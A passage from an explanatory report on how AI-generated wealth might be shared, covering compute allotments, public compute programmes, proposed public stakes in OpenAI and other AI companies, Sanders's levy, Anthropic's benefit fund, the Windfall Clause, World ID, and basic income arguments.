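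Training a competitive model would take a far bigger pool. The largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has 1.475 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI. About 750 million people would have to pool their shares to match it. The shares of around 20 million people should be enough for a training run on the scale of GPT-4, since Epoch AI notes that a developer with a million H100-equivalents could carry out dozens of such runs at the same time. But GPT-4 came out in 2023, and free models have long since overtaken it.

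Compute is only part of what the pool would need. Chips exchange data constantly during training, so they have to be close together with fast connections between them, and scattered minutes on chips around the world would be of little use. Colossus 2's computing equipment can draw 1,246 megawatts, more than enough to power a city the size of San Diego. The pool would also need engineers who know how to train a large model, and they are expensive. It would have to pay for failures too. Most of the compute that OpenAI spent on research and development in 2024 went to research and experiments rather than final training runs.

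A small group that mainly wants control might be better off buying its own hardware. An H100 costs about $25,000, by Epoch AI's figures, so the 500 or so people whose shares add up to one chip could buy one for about $50 each. They would still need a server, a place to put it and someone to look after it, but no outside company could cut off their access.

Some people have already formed a co-operative, the Inference Cooperative, to provide AI models to its members. Its *Compute Working Group* looks into which computing infrastructure members would prefer, proposes changes for their approval, and helps carry out the ones they adopt. Members therefore have a say over which machines the co-operative uses, which a lone voucher holder would lack. That say comes from the co-operative's rules, though, so members could have it whether they paid in compute or in cash.

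### Public programmes

Governments already provide compute, but mostly to researchers and businesses. In the United States, a federal task force proposed a National AI Research Resource in 2023 that would cost $2.6 billion over six years. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* calls it the most developed national plan of its kind. Researchers would use a single portal to access a mix of federal computing power and data, and one aim is to draw a wider range of people into AI research. The National Science Foundation opened a pilot in January 2024, and researchers and teachers must apply with a specific project to use it.

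In Europe, the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking pools publicly owned supercomputers across its member states. A 2024 amendment to its rules added "AI Factories", which adapt this capacity for training AI and offer it to European users. India subsidises the rental of chips. Its government said in 2025 that the IndiaAI Mission had made about 38,000 available to start-ups, researchers and students for around 65 rupees (roughly 75 US cents) an hour.

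If India had shared those chips equally among its 1.45 billion people, each person would have received a little over two seconds of chip time a day. This is probably the main reason governments concentrate public compute on chosen projects. A thousand hours is enough for one researcher to train a small model, but a thousand people given an hour each would mostly use it to chat with AI. The drawback is that officials decide whose project deserves the time. *Institutions for the Post-Scarcity of Judgment* also warns that when governments try to build a complete national AI industry, from chips to models, the contracts tend to go to a few favoured domestic suppliers.

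Programmes for ordinary residents usually provide a finished chatbot instead of computing time. Estonia, for example, announced in 2025 that it would give about 20,000 secondary-school students AI tools from that September and train their teachers to use them. The students have access only while the programme lasts, and they don't own a share of computing power that they could sell.

### The case for compute over cash

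An opinion piece in CoinDesk (2024) argued for giving people compute, the resource that drives the AI economy, instead of financial support. This argument is weak on its own, since people with money can buy compute, but it becomes stronger if compute gets scarce. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run AI models is growing about 3.4-fold a year, while demand at current prices is growing about tenfold. If that continues, the best AI will get more expensive and everyday users will have to switch to smaller models, although Epoch AI expects these to improve quickly too.

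An allotment of compute would protect people against such a shortage. If the rent of an H100 doubles from $2 to $4 an hour, a $34 cheque buys 8.5 hours of chip time instead of 17, while someone with a right to 17 hours keeps them all and can sell them for $68. A legislature could get the same result by tying the cash payment to the price of compute, but it might stop raising the payment once it became too expensive. Taking a fixed fraction of the chips would make the adjustment automatic.

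A guaranteed share of compute might also matter to democracy in the way that free schooling does, whatever its resale value. *Institutions for the Post-Scarcity of Judgment* suggests that giving everyone one vote rests on the idea that citizens bring roughly similar powers of thought to a decision. If people come to rely on AI to understand a tax bill or a planning dispute, these powers will depend partly on which model each person can afford to run.

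But an equal minimum still leaves access unequal, because the rich can buy more. If people can sell their shares, those short of money will sell to richer people, and the gap in access will widen. If they can't, the shares won't help them pay the rent. For this political purpose, it might be better to give everyone a good free AI service and cash as well.

Compute is also an incomplete way to insure people against losing their wages to AI, because its value follows the rent of chips, which may turn out to be only a small part of the profits from AI. Some economists would therefore hand out a broader kind of capital. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) uses the term "universal basic capital" for giving each person a right to a share of the income from capital. It describes a proposal by Garman (2025) to make large firms transfer part of their stock to a public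 fund, which would issue equal "supershares" to everyone. It also cites Korinek and Lockwood (2026), who favour spreading shares in AI companies widely while nobody yet knows how AI will develop. If the companies become enormously profitable, people will already own part of them, and governments may have less need to tax capital heavily later.

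## What public stakes in AI companies have been proposed or created?

Several American plans from 2026 would spread AI companies' shares more widely, as Korinek and Lockwood recommend. OpenAI has discussed giving the US government a few per cent of its stock, while Senator Bernie Sanders wants the public to take half of every large AI company. President Donald Trump likes the idea of a public stake but has not chosen a method. By December, only Anthropic had set shares aside, and it keeps them in its own subsidiary.

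The table compares these plans with a gift of shares that SpaceX and its chief executive, Elon Musk, have promised to American children.

| Plan | Source of the shares | Legal holder | Payout | Right to sell | Vote | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's offer | Gift of 1–5% of OpenAI | US government or a public fund | Returns to citizens, amount unresolved | Unresolved | Unresolved | Talks reported in July |
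| Trump's partnership | Unresolved | US government | Unresolved | Unresolved | Unresolved | Remarks and planned meetings |
| Sanders's bill | Levy of 50% on large AI companies | Fund in the Treasury | 5% of the fund's value a year | The fund | Seven commissioners | Introduced in June, not law |
| Anthropic's fund | Anthropic | An LLC that Anthropic owns | Anthropic's board decides | Anthropic | None for the public | Holds 5% of shares |
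| SpaceX gift | SpaceX and Musk | Each child's account | None before adulthood | The holder, as an adult | Depends on how the account invests | Promised in November |

### OpenAI's offer

OpenAI's April paper did not specify who would contribute the first shares to its Public Wealth Fund, but the company was already talking to the White House about providing some itself. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Proposes Handing Over Up To 5% Stake To US Government* reports that OpenAI had offered to donate between 1 and 5 per cent of its equity, and that the talks had lasted more than a year. Citizens would share the returns. The Financial Times first reported a possible 5 per cent stake in early July, according to Reuters' *OpenAI reportedly proposes handing US government 5 percent stake* (2026).

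*Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%* (Stan, 2026) puts OpenAI's value in June at about $850 billion. A 5% stake would be worth $42.5 billion, about half of what Alaska's oil fund holds for a state of some 740,000 people. Divided among everyone in the United States, the stake would be worth roughly $125 per person in total, not per year.

Taxpayers might not pay for these shares, but if OpenAI issued new ones, its existing shareholders' stakes would be worth less. The OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls the company, could instead hand over some of its own shares. The public would then gain less than it seems to, because the foundation is already supposed to use its wealth for the public's benefit.

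A gift of OpenAI stock also wouldn't create the broad fund that the April paper describes, unless the fund gradually sold the stock to buy shares in other companies or rival developers donated their own stock too.

OpenAI probably has motives besides generosity. Reuters notes that AI companies were facing more scrutiny in Washington over the misuse of their models and whether Americans would share in their profits. Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suggests that OpenAI and Anthropic may want insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their struggle to make a profit. Giving up 5 per cent would also benefit OpenAI's investors if it kept Congress from taking 50 per cent.

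The talks don't seem to have produced a deal by the autumn. In late October, *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans* (Pollard and Grantham-Philips, 2026) still described the Public Wealth Fund as a proposal. It reported that Altman had talked with lawmakers from both parties about sharing equity, but that the AI companies had not settled how their plans would work or who would choose the beneficiaries. OpenAI has a reason to decide soon, because it plans to sell shares to the general public for the first time in 2027, through an initial public offering (IPO), and investors will want to know beforehand whether the government will get 5 per cent.

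### Trump's proposed partnership

In early June, Trump was planning to meet AI companies about giving Americans equity in them, though Stan points out that no legal mechanism for this existed. Hale (2026) reports in *'It would make 'em rich'* that Trump argued later that month that a government stake would make people rich, and that they would like AI better if they benefited from its success.

Under Trump, the government has taken stakes in Intel and IBM. In August 2025 it received about 10 per cent of Intel, the chipmaker, in exchange for grants it had already awarded. Repeating this with OpenAI or Anthropic would be harder because they have no grants of that size to convert. The government would have to acquire the shares through a gift, a purchase or some other bargain.

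Even if a president obtained the shares on his own, he could not use the dividends to send everyone a cheque, because the Constitution lets the Treasury spend only what Congress has appropriated. Without a new law, Americans would own the stake only collectively, through the government. Trump had proposed an American sovereign wealth fund in an earlier executive order, but neither he nor Congress seems to have followed up the June remarks with an order or a law that would put AI shares into one.

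### Shares in children's accounts

Trump Accounts, a federal savings programme for children, have given AI companies and their founders another way to hand out shares. Bloomberg News' *Trump rings Wall Street opening bell, hails Trump accounts* (2026) describes them as tax-advantaged investment accounts for American citizens under 18. The government puts $1,000 into the account of each child born between 2025 and 2028. Friends and family had contributed more than $1 billion by late November (Revell, *Trump Accounts explained*, 2026). SpaceX and Musk then promised to give two SpaceX shares to every active account.

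One of Anthropic's seven co-founders may also donate to Trump Accounts. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 20 November that a large donation was coming but did not name the donor or the amount, according to EconoTimes' *Bessent Says Anthropic Founder Plans Large Trump Accounts Donation* (2026).

Trump Accounts are the closest thing Americans have to the individual holdings in Altman's 2021 essay. Each child has a separate account and can eventually spend the money on anything. But Altman's fund was for adults, and nearly four in five Americans are too old to open a Trump Account. Altman would also have required companies to contribute new shares every year, whereas Trump Accounts will get more SpaceX stock only if Musk chooses to donate again.

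The children may not end up with SpaceX stock. The 2025 law that created the accounts generally requires them to invest in low-cost index funds, which spread money across many American companies. If that rule applies to Musk's gift, each child will get index fund shares instead of two SpaceX shares. That would be a safer investment for most families but a smaller stake in AI, and the fund's managers would cast the shareholder votes.

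### Sanders's 50 per cent levy

Sanders, an independent from Vermont, wants Congress to take shares in AI companies rather than wait for donations. In *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, published in the New York Times, he argues that AI companies built their models from humanity's books, songs, code and conversations, mostly without permission or payment. He thinks the public should therefore share in AI wealth, as Alaskans and Norwegians share in their oil wealth.

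This is a decent argument for paying the public something, but it doesn't obviously justify paying half. The companies also put in chips, electricity and research, and it is hard to say how much of a model's value comes from the text it was trained on. People all over the world wrote that text, but Sanders would send the payments only to Americans.

On 18 June 2026 Sanders introduced a bill that would impose a one-time 50 per cent tax on the stock of large AI companies. The tax would cover any company with at least $200 million in annual sales from AI services, AI data centres, AI computing infrastructure or advanced robotics, according to the bill's summary, *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*. Companies would have to pay within 90 days of the bill becoming law or, if they qualify later, within 90 days of qualifying.

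As under Altman's levy, a company would presumably pay by issuing new shares. If Tarn Compute, with its 1,000 shares, issued 500 more, the public fund would own only a third of the company. To give the fund the half that Sanders promises, Tarn would have to issue 1,000, and the founder's stake would fall from 10 per cent to 5. According to the summary, companies must also pay in exact proportion to their existing equity. For Tarn, this seems to mean issuing 100 voting shares and 900 non-voting ones, so the fund would get half the votes as well as half the profits.

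A company with $199 million in AI sales would owe nothing, but at $200 million it would owe half its stock, so start-ups close to the threshold might turn customers away or split into several firms. Investors would also pay less for a young company if they expected to lose half of it as soon as it succeeded. Each company would give up stock only once, but the levy would keep applying to new companies, so it would not remove the fear of future levies that worried Meade.

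The bill includes some sensible measures against tax avoidance. Anyone who bought more than $25 million of AI products or services would have to report the purchase to the tax authorities, who could then check the seller's figures. A company that moved abroad would still owe the tax if its managers stayed in the United States or most of its shareholders remained the same.

Companies that also do other things would have to separate their AI business, again within 90 days. The public would own half of the AI business and none of the rest. This deadline looks unrealistic, given that AT&T had about two years to prepare for its break-up in 1984. It is also hard to say where to split a company like Google, which uses AI to rank search results and choose advertisements. If search counts as AI, the public gets half of one of the most profitable businesses in the world. Otherwise, Google's search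 company might have to rent the models it runs on from a company it no longer owns.

In *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, the senator's office estimates that all these stakes would be worth $7 trillion at current prices, which would make the fund more than three times the size of Norway's. The fund would pay 5 per cent of its value, or $350 billion, to the Treasury each year. The office's figure of more than $1,000 for everyone in America comes from dividing up that entire payout, although Sanders also wants the fund to help pay for health care, education and housing.

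The fund would need $350 billion in cash every year, but fast-growing technology companies tend to pay small dividends or none. Selling shares on this scale would be difficult. According to EconoTimes, Anthropic raised about $93.5 billion in its record IPO, and the fund would have to sell almost four times as much in its first year. If it sold 5 per cent of its shares every year and received no new ones, the public's half of each company would shrink to 47.5 per cent after one year and about 30 per cent after ten. To keep its voting power, the fund would have to press the companies for bigger dividends, which would leave them less to invest.

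Sanders's office also says that if AI stocks fall, the companies would bear the losses and the federal government would not. This is misleading because the government would own half the stock and so bear half of any loss in its value, even though it would have paid nothing for its shares. If the fund fell by half to $3.5 trillion, a $1,000 payment would fall to $500.

Unlike most of the other plans, the bill specifies who would vote the fund's shares. A seven-member commission would use them to block decisions that hurt the public. The president would nominate the members from a list provided by Congress, and the Senate would confirm them. No more than four could belong to the same party, and some seats would go to people with AI safety expertise and to representatives of labour and privacy interests. Sanders's article also promised the government equal representation on each company's board,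 but the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* summary mentions only voting shares.

The summary calls the levy an excise tax, which may be meant to avoid a constitutional challenge. Congress has to divide a "direct" tax among the states in proportion to their population, which would be unworkable for a tax on companies clustered in a few states. Excise taxes are exempt. The companies would almost certainly argue in court that a tax on half their stock is a direct tax whatever Congress calls it, or that it takes their property without compensation.

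The bill has not become law and will lapse if it does not pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, though Sanders could reintroduce it. He quotes OpenAI, Anthropic and Musk to show that his idea has support, but none of the quotations comes close to endorsing a 50 per cent levy. OpenAI was discussing a gift of at most 5 per cent. Musk wanted the federal government to send cheques for a "universal high income", which would give people no shares. Anthropic had suggested "national sovereign wealth funds with stakes in AI" in a paper on economic policy, but the passage Sanders quotes gives no size for those stakes.

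### Anthropic's own fund

In October 2026 Anthropic announced the Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, a limited liability company that it wholly owns and that would hold 5 per cent of Anthropic's stock. The fund is a vehicle for corporate giving, not a national fund. It gives citizens no stake in Anthropic, and nobody outside the company has a right to a payment from it.

Anthropic has not decided who the recipients would be. *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) mentions large donations to traditional non-profits and payments to "specific populations" as possibilities. It gives the labour market as an example of a problem that may need bolder approaches, because AI could create enormous wealth while making many people's jobs less secure.

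Anthropic contributed 846,840,960 shares to its own subsidiary, according to its IPO filing, which is quoted in Token Runner's *Five Percent, If* (2026). The shares were worth about $70 billion at the IPO price of $83, but Anthropic hasn't yet given them away. Accountants don't count them as outstanding while the subsidiary holds them, and any dividend on them would stay within Anthropic. The other shareholders will bear a cost only when the subsidiary donates the shares, or sells them and gives away the money. Brian Mittendorf, an accounting professor at Ohio State University, told Pollard and Grantham-Philips that the announcement was more "an intention to do things in the future rather than an act now".

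It is unclear whether Anthropic's shareholders voted on the fund. The announcement made the commitment subject to their approval. Eight days later, the filing reported that the company had already contributed the shares but did not mention a vote. In late November, Pollard (2026) still wrote in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* that Anthropic "plans" to dedicate them.

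Anthropic's board may add up to 2 per cent more to the fund's stake each time the share price rises 50 per cent above the previous milestone, starting from the IPO price. The price must have closed above the new milestone on at least 90 of the last 120 trading days. Because the shares began trading in November 2026, the first addition can't come before the spring of 2027.

From a share price of $83, the first three milestones are $124.50, $186.75 and about $280. If the board added the maximum each time, the fund kept all its shares and Anthropic issued no others, the stake would rise to about 6.9, 8.7 and 10.5 per cent. These figures are slightly below 7, 9 and 11 because each new issue increases the total number of shares. The price would have to more than triple for the fund's percentage to double, and the board could still decide to add nothing. Anthropic compares this to the pay packages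 that give technology executives more stock as their companies grow, except that this stock is for the public's benefit.

Anthropic also says it expects roughly 20 per cent of its shares to go to the public good, but about three-quarters of that comes from older commitments. The co-founders have pledged to give away 80 per cent of their equity, which Pollard values at $112 billion at the IPO price, and the company matches its employees' stock donations. These gifts could do a great deal of good, but they too are philanthropy.

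A charitable foundation would have restricted Anthropic more than an LLC. Foundations must distribute at least 5 per cent of their endowment every year and disclose more than the law requires of an LLC. An LLC can also make some payments to individuals that a charity could not, which would be useful if Anthropic wanted to help people who had lost their jobs. The choice doesn't appear to be a way to avoid tax, since Anthropic can claim a deduction only once the shares reach a public charity.

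Phil Buchanan, who runs the Center for Effective Philanthropy, welcomed the commitment but found it too abstract to judge. Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of the AI industry, accused Anthropic of courting public favour "while still holding control". Marcus is right that Anthropic still holds control, because its board decides who gets the money until it approves a governance structure for the fund. Anthropic's promise not to spend the equity on lobbying or political giving is one of the few limits it has announced.

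Anthropic could still give the public a firmer claim. The filing allows the fund to transfer its shares to a third party, so the board could give them to an independent trust whose rules require it to pay, for example, every worker who loses a job to AI. Those workers could then sue the trust if it didn't pay.

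## Who would receive a share, and how much would it be worth?

Most of the stakes that companies and politicians proposed in 2026 would be worth very little to each of the about 342 million people who live in the United States. OpenAI (2026) put its value at $852 billion in March, after raising $122 billion from investors. A 5 per cent stake would then have been worth $42.6 billion, or about $125 per resident. If a fund paid out 5 per cent of its value every year, as Sanders proposes, each person would get about $6.

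By November, OpenAI had reportedly raised $11 billion at a higher valuation of $1.25 trillion, which would make the stake worth $183 per person and raise the payout to $9 a year (Deutscher, 2026).

The table adds two other stakes. Its last column shows how much each would have to grow to pay every resident $15,650 a year, the 2025 federal poverty guideline for someone living alone.

| Stake | Total value | Value per resident | Yearly payout | Growth needed |
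|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of OpenAI, March price | $42.6 billion | $125 | $6 | 2,500-fold |
| 5% of OpenAI, November price | $62.5 billion | $183 | $9 | 1,700-fold |
| Anthropic's fund, IPO price | $70 billion | $205 | $10 | 1,500-fold |
| Sanders's fund | $7 trillion | $20,500 | $1,023 | 15-fold |

The Anthropic row assumes that the company gives its whole fund to American residents, which it has not proposed. Sanders's payment is more than a hundred times OpenAI's because he would take a share ten times as large from the whole industry. If all the companies he wants to tax gave up 5 per cent instead of half, each person would get about $102 a year.

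### How far the companies would have to grow

To pay everyone $15,650 a year, Sanders's fund would need about $107 trillion, so the companies would have to be worth a combined $214 trillion. The fund would reach that size in 29 years if it grew 10 per cent a year after inflation and payouts, or in 15 years if it grew 20 per cent. The payments would total $5.4 trillion a year, roughly a sixth of what the American economy produces today. That might be affordable if AI made the economy several times larger.

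People who live together each need less money. The 2025 poverty guideline for a family of four was $32,150, or about $8,000 per person, which the fund could pay if it grew eightfold. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders expects the fund to eventually secure a "decent and dignified standard of living", but only if AI companies keep growing as fast as many analysts predict.

OpenAI's offer would not reach that amount on any believable assumption, because the company would have to be worth about $2.1 quadrillion, several times the value of everything the world's households own.

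### What could shrink the payout

All of these figures depend on share prices, which can fall. OpenAI set out in September to raise money at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion, but by December it was struggling to raise $20 billion even at $1.25 trillion, according to *OpenAI Struggles to Close $20 Billion Funding Round as Investors Balk* (Faisal, 2026). At the lower valuation, a 5 per cent stake would be worth $62.5 billion, so a public fund that wanted to sell one would have to find buyers for about three times as much stock as OpenAI was struggling to sell.

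New shares would also reduce the public's percentage. If the public had owned 5 per cent of OpenAI before the March round, its stake would have fallen to about 4.3 per cent. As with Tarn Compute's new shares, the public would lose money only if the company sold the shares too cheaply or wasted the cash. OpenAI has committed to spend more than $665 billion on chips and data centres, according to a report that Deutscher cites. If it paid for all of this by selling new shares at its November valuation, a 5 per cent stake would shrink to 3.3 per cent.

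Most of that $665 billion will become revenue for chip makers and data-centre owners, who may end up with much of the profit from AI. *Public finance in the age of AI* (Korinek and Lockwood, 2026) distinguishes the normal return on an investment from rents, which are returns above the level needed to attract the investment. If the companies that produce compute earn monopoly rents, a government can tax those rents without discouraging useful investment. A stake in OpenAI alone would give the public none of them. Sanders's fund would do better because his levy also covers AI computing infrastructure.

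Customers may get much of the benefit too, since competing AI companies have to cut their prices. OpenAI's sales were running at $50 billion a year in the autumn. Even if it had no costs and paid all of that to shareholders, a 5 per cent stake would bring each American only $7 a year. The fund would therefore have to sell some of its shares to pay the $9 in the table.

The fear of future levies that worried Meade could also lower share prices. Korinek and Lockwood find that an unexpected, one-off tax on existing capital does less economic damage than taxing the normal return on capital every year, but they consider it impractical, partly because of that fear. Investors who want a 4 per cent return will pay $100 for a share that pays $4 a year. If they see a 2 per cent chance each year of a new levy taking half the company, they expect to lose 1 per cent of the share's value annually and will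 pay only $80. A 20 per cent fall would reduce Sanders's fund to $5.6 trillion and each person's payment to about $820.

### Shares as insurance

An uncertain payout could still be useful if it rises when people need it most. In Korinek and Lockwood's model, as capital's share of income approaches 100 per cent, the most a government can raise by taxing wages falls towards zero as a share of output. Shares in AI companies would probably pay more in that situation. If AI progress stalls, the shares will earn only a modest return, but most people will still have their wages.

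Korinek and Lockwood suggest that governments use tax revenue to buy shares. Investors would have less to fear from a government that bought its stake, but taxpayers would have to provide the money. A 5 per cent stake in OpenAI would cost each resident $183. The public would be better off only if the shares yielded more than anything else the government could have done with the money.

Korinek and Lockwood would rely mainly on taxing consumption for regular revenue in an economy with little human work. American households spend roughly $21 trillion a year, so a 2 per cent tax on all of that would raise about $420 billion, more than Sanders's fund would pay out. Sanders's levy would fall on shareholders, but recipients would themselves pay the consumption tax, so only those who spent less than average would gain.

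Korinek and Lockwood disclose that Korinek has an unpaid seat on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council, though Anthropic had no input into their analysis. In *Discussion of Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood*, Weinzierl (2025) compares the changes AI may bring to public finance with the creation of the welfare state, and notes that governments have sometimes responded late to such changes. That is a decent reason to start buying shares early, since they will cost far more once everyone can see that AI is replacing wages.

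### Who owns AI companies already

Many Americans already own a little of the AI industry through their pensions. Hornstein reports in *An Anthropic Windfall Could Await State Pension Funds* that some of the biggest public pension plans stood to gain from Anthropic long before any proposal for a public stake could take effect.

Most American public pensions promise a benefit based on salary and years of service, so a good investment mainly reduces what the government has to pay in. A retired teacher's pension may not change at all. Workers with a 401(k), a personal retirement account, get the gains directly.

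The Federal Reserve's Survey of Consumer Finances found that 58 per cent of American families owned stock in 2022, either directly or through funds and retirement accounts. The richest tenth of households hold nearly nine-tenths of all household-owned stock by value.

Sanders's levy would take half the value of people's shares in the taxed companies and give each resident a claim on about $20,500 of the fund's assets. On paper, only people who owned more than about $41,000 of those companies' stock would lose. The median stock-owning family had about $52,000 in stocks of all kinds, so most families would gain. But they couldn't sell their part of the fund, so it would be less useful than the same amount in a retirement account.

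Foreign shareholders would also pay. Norway's oil fund, which Sanders cites as a model, owns a lot of stock in American technology companies and would lose half of any holdings the levy covered.

### Children, migrants and later generations

Sanders's office promises payments to "everyone in America", while Newsday (2026) describes them as going to every American. The difference matters to the more than 20 million residents who are not citizens. Excluding them would raise everyone else's payment by only about $70 a year. They can lose their jobs to AI like anyone else, so such a small increase looks like a poor reason to leave them out.

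A better reason is that a large payment might attract people to the country. Few would move to America for $1,000 a year, but $15,650 would be a strong incentive. The government could require new arrivals to wait a few years for payments. Paying people according to how long they had lived in the country might be harder, because the Supreme Court struck down a similar Alaskan plan in 1982.

About 22 per cent of residents are children. Paying only adults, as Altman proposed in 2021, would raise Sanders's payment to about $1,300, but a couple with two children would get $2,600 instead of $4,100. If children qualify, their parents could spend the money on food and rent now, or the government could hold it until the children grow up, as it does with Trump Accounts.

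People born after a one-time handout of shares would get only what their parents had kept. A permanent fund could include them, provided it doesn't pay out too much too early. If Sanders's fund earned 4 per cent a year after inflation and paid out 5 per cent, it would have about 55 per cent of its original value after 50 years, and more people would probably be sharing it.

Korinek and Lockwood study a similar choice in a more distant future, when autonomous AI systems own and accumulate capital. Taxing more of that capital now leaves less to grow. In a simple version of their model, the best yearly tax rate equals the rate at which people discount the future, which economists commonly put at around 4 per cent. Someone who gave more weight to later generations would choose a lower tax rate.

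### The other 96 per cent of humanity

The American plans would give nothing to people outside the United States, who make up nearly all of the world's population. Yet two common reasons for sharing AI profits apply to them as well. *Democratising AI* (2023) mentions the need to avoid a wider gap between countries that lead in AI and those that lag behind. Like Sanders, it also points to the human work behind the training data.

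Dividing Sanders's $350 billion a year among 8.2 billion people would give each person $43 a year, enough for about two weeks at the World Bank's extreme poverty line of $3 a day. That would matter more to a farmer in Malawi than $1,000 would to most Americans, but Congress seems very unlikely to vote for a worldwide payment.

In *The Windfall Clause*, O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues (2020) at Oxford's Centre for the Governance of AI proposed a way to share AI profits without relying on national governments. AI companies would sign a binding contract to donate part of their profits if those profits ever became enormous, meaning roughly 1 per cent of the world's annual output. The amount a company owed would rise in brackets, as with income tax.

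| Profits as a share of world output | Share of profits in this bracket to donate |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

A company with profits equal to 2 per cent of world output would owe nothing on the first 0.1 percentage points, 1 per cent of the next 0.9 points and 20 per cent of the last point. Its donation would equal 0.209 per cent of world output, or about a tenth of its profits.

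In another of their examples, a company makes $5 trillion in 2060, when the world's output is $268 trillion, and owes $488 billion. Shared equally among the about 10 billion people who may be alive then, this comes to $49 each. But the Clause doesn't require equal payments, and O'Keefe and colleagues leave open whether the money should go to individuals, governments or the charities that could do the most good with it.

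World output was about $117 trillion in 2025, so a company would owe nothing on its first $117 billion of profit, and the 20 per cent rate would start at $1.17 trillion. OpenAI would owe nothing today even if all its revenue were profit.

This delay makes the Clause cheap to sign. O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues (2019) supposed in *The Windfall Clause*, a shorter version of the proposal, that a company had a 1 per cent chance of earning that $5 trillion by 2060 and would then owe $488 billion every year. They put the expected cost at $649 million after discounting for the long wait, about 60 per cent more than America's largest corporate donor gave in cash in 2015. Directors have to act in their company's interest, but a court would probably let them take on a cost of that size in return for public goodwill.

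By the same reasoning, companies would find the Clause harder to sign as AI improves. If the windfall had a 20 per cent chance of happening, the expected cost would be about $13 billion, and higher if the windfall might come well before 2060.

### Objections to the Windfall Clause

Elected governments could tax the windfall instead. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that taxation has more democratic legitimacy and is probably easier to enforce, and they would let a well-designed global tax replace the Clause. But a national tax would mostly benefit the country where the company is based, and they think a voluntary promise is more achievable.

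O'Keefe and colleagues also worry that a company could evade its promise under the Windfall Clause. Any company that owed money under the Clause would be among the most powerful organisations on Earth, with the means to find loopholes or put pressure on judges. Their suggested remedies include giving the recipients access to any AI that would help the company in court. OpenAI's history gives some reason to doubt that a company would keep such a promise. Its early investors agreed to cap their returns at 100 times their investment, an arrangement O'Keefe and colleagues cite as similar to the Clause, but OpenAI abandoned its profit caps when it restructured in 2025.

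Companies that sign might find it harder to raise money than rivals that don't. To help with this, O'Keefe and colleagues suggest donating shares instead of cash, so that the company could still offer new investors a superior claim on its profits. The donated shares would carry no votes, so the Clause distributes the benefits of advanced AI but not control over it, as O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge.

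There may also be a safety benefit. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) models companies that race to develop AI and risk causing a disaster. If the winner has to donate part of the prize, each company has less to gain from winning. The effect depends partly on how much companies dislike donating, since a company that was happy to donate its winnings would still want to win.

O'Keefe and colleagues discuss an alternative called a Sovereign Automation Fund, which would be a global version of a citizen equity stake. A public body would buy shares in AI companies, then give everyone in the world dividends and votes that they could not sell. The fund would start working immediately instead of waiting for a windfall, but someone would have to pay for the shares. Company boards could also resist with a "poison pill", a defence that makes it very expensive for one buyer to acquire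 more than about 10 or 15 per cent of the shares.

### Paying each person once

Any global payment needs a way to stop people from collecting it twice. World ID, from the project Altman co-founded as Worldcoin, might provide one. It uses a device called the Orb to photograph a person's irises and turn their patterns into a code. If nobody with the same code has enrolled before, the person gets a digital credential that lets them prove to a website that they are a unique human without giving their name.

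The credential has found commercial uses. In *World Foundation raises $52 million in token sale to scale proof-of-human infrastructure*, Dina (2026) reports that the credential is spreading to Zoom, Docusign and Tinder. In *World brings biometric proof of human to banking and AI agents*, Singal (2026) describes new tools to help banks fight fraud.

The project hopes to enrol a billion people but had scanned only about 17 million by late 2025, or about one in 480 people worldwide. People in more than 150 countries can now download the app, according to EconoTimes' *World Opens Its Identity App for Downloads in More Than 150 Countries* (2026), but they still have to visit an Orb to prove they are human.

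Even a very accurate scanner would make many mistakes at this scale. Suppose it confused two people only once in a trillion comparisons. Enrolling 8.2 billion people involves about 34 quintillion comparisons, so there would be around 34 million false matches. Millions of people would need another way to claim their money.

Privacy regulators have been hostile. Kenya suspended the scans in 2023, and its High Court later ordered the project to delete the data it had collected there. Spain ordered a halt in 2024. In early 2025 Brazil banned the project from paying people for scans, saying the money could undermine their free consent. This objection would be much stronger for an AI dividend, because poor people could hardly refuse a scan that brought them an income for life. The project has added protections, such as splitting each iris code among several organisations, but people still cannot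 replace their irises if their codes leak.

World ID would add little to a purely American plan, since the Treasury used tax and Social Security records to send stimulus payments to most of the population in 2020 and 2021. An iris code also can't show where its owner lives or whether they are still alive. World ID would be more useful in countries with poor records, although India has enrolled more than a billion people in its own biometric system, Aadhaar.

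### Income as the power to refuse

A payment can give people power even if it comes with no vote, as the philosopher Karl Widerquist argues in *Independence, Propertylessness, and Basic Income* (2013). People need land and other resources to live, but property law reserves nearly all of them for their owners. Someone who owns nothing has no land to farm or build a house on, so they have to work for someone who does. They can choose between employers but cannot refuse all of them. Widerquist thinks that free people must have this power to say no, and that a society which enforces property rights therefore owes everyone an unconditional income large enough to cover their basic needs.

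None of the 2026 stakes comes close to providing enough to live on. At the poverty guideline, OpenAI's $9 would support someone for about five hours and Sanders's $1,023 for 24 days. Widerquist's argument perhaps puts too much weight on that threshold, because 24 days of support could be enough for someone to turn down a bad job and look for a better one, though they would still have to take some job within a month.

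Altman's 2021 estimate of $13,500 per adult comes much closer, but is still below the $15,650 guideline for someone living alone. A couple would receive $27,000, which is above their guideline of $21,150. A single parent with two children would receive only about half of their guideline, because Altman's fund would pay nothing for children. If the levy lowered prices enough to cut the payment to just under $10,000, the couple would also fall slightly short.

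In the OpenResearch trial, people who received $1,000 a month cut their hours only slightly, so most of them did not use the money to quit. Widerquist could reply that employers have to make better offers to workers who can leave, even if few of them do. The trial found no such improvement in people's jobs on average, but its payments stopped after three years, so anyone who gave up a career would have needed another one afterward.

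## Do shares give citizens a say in how an AI company is run?

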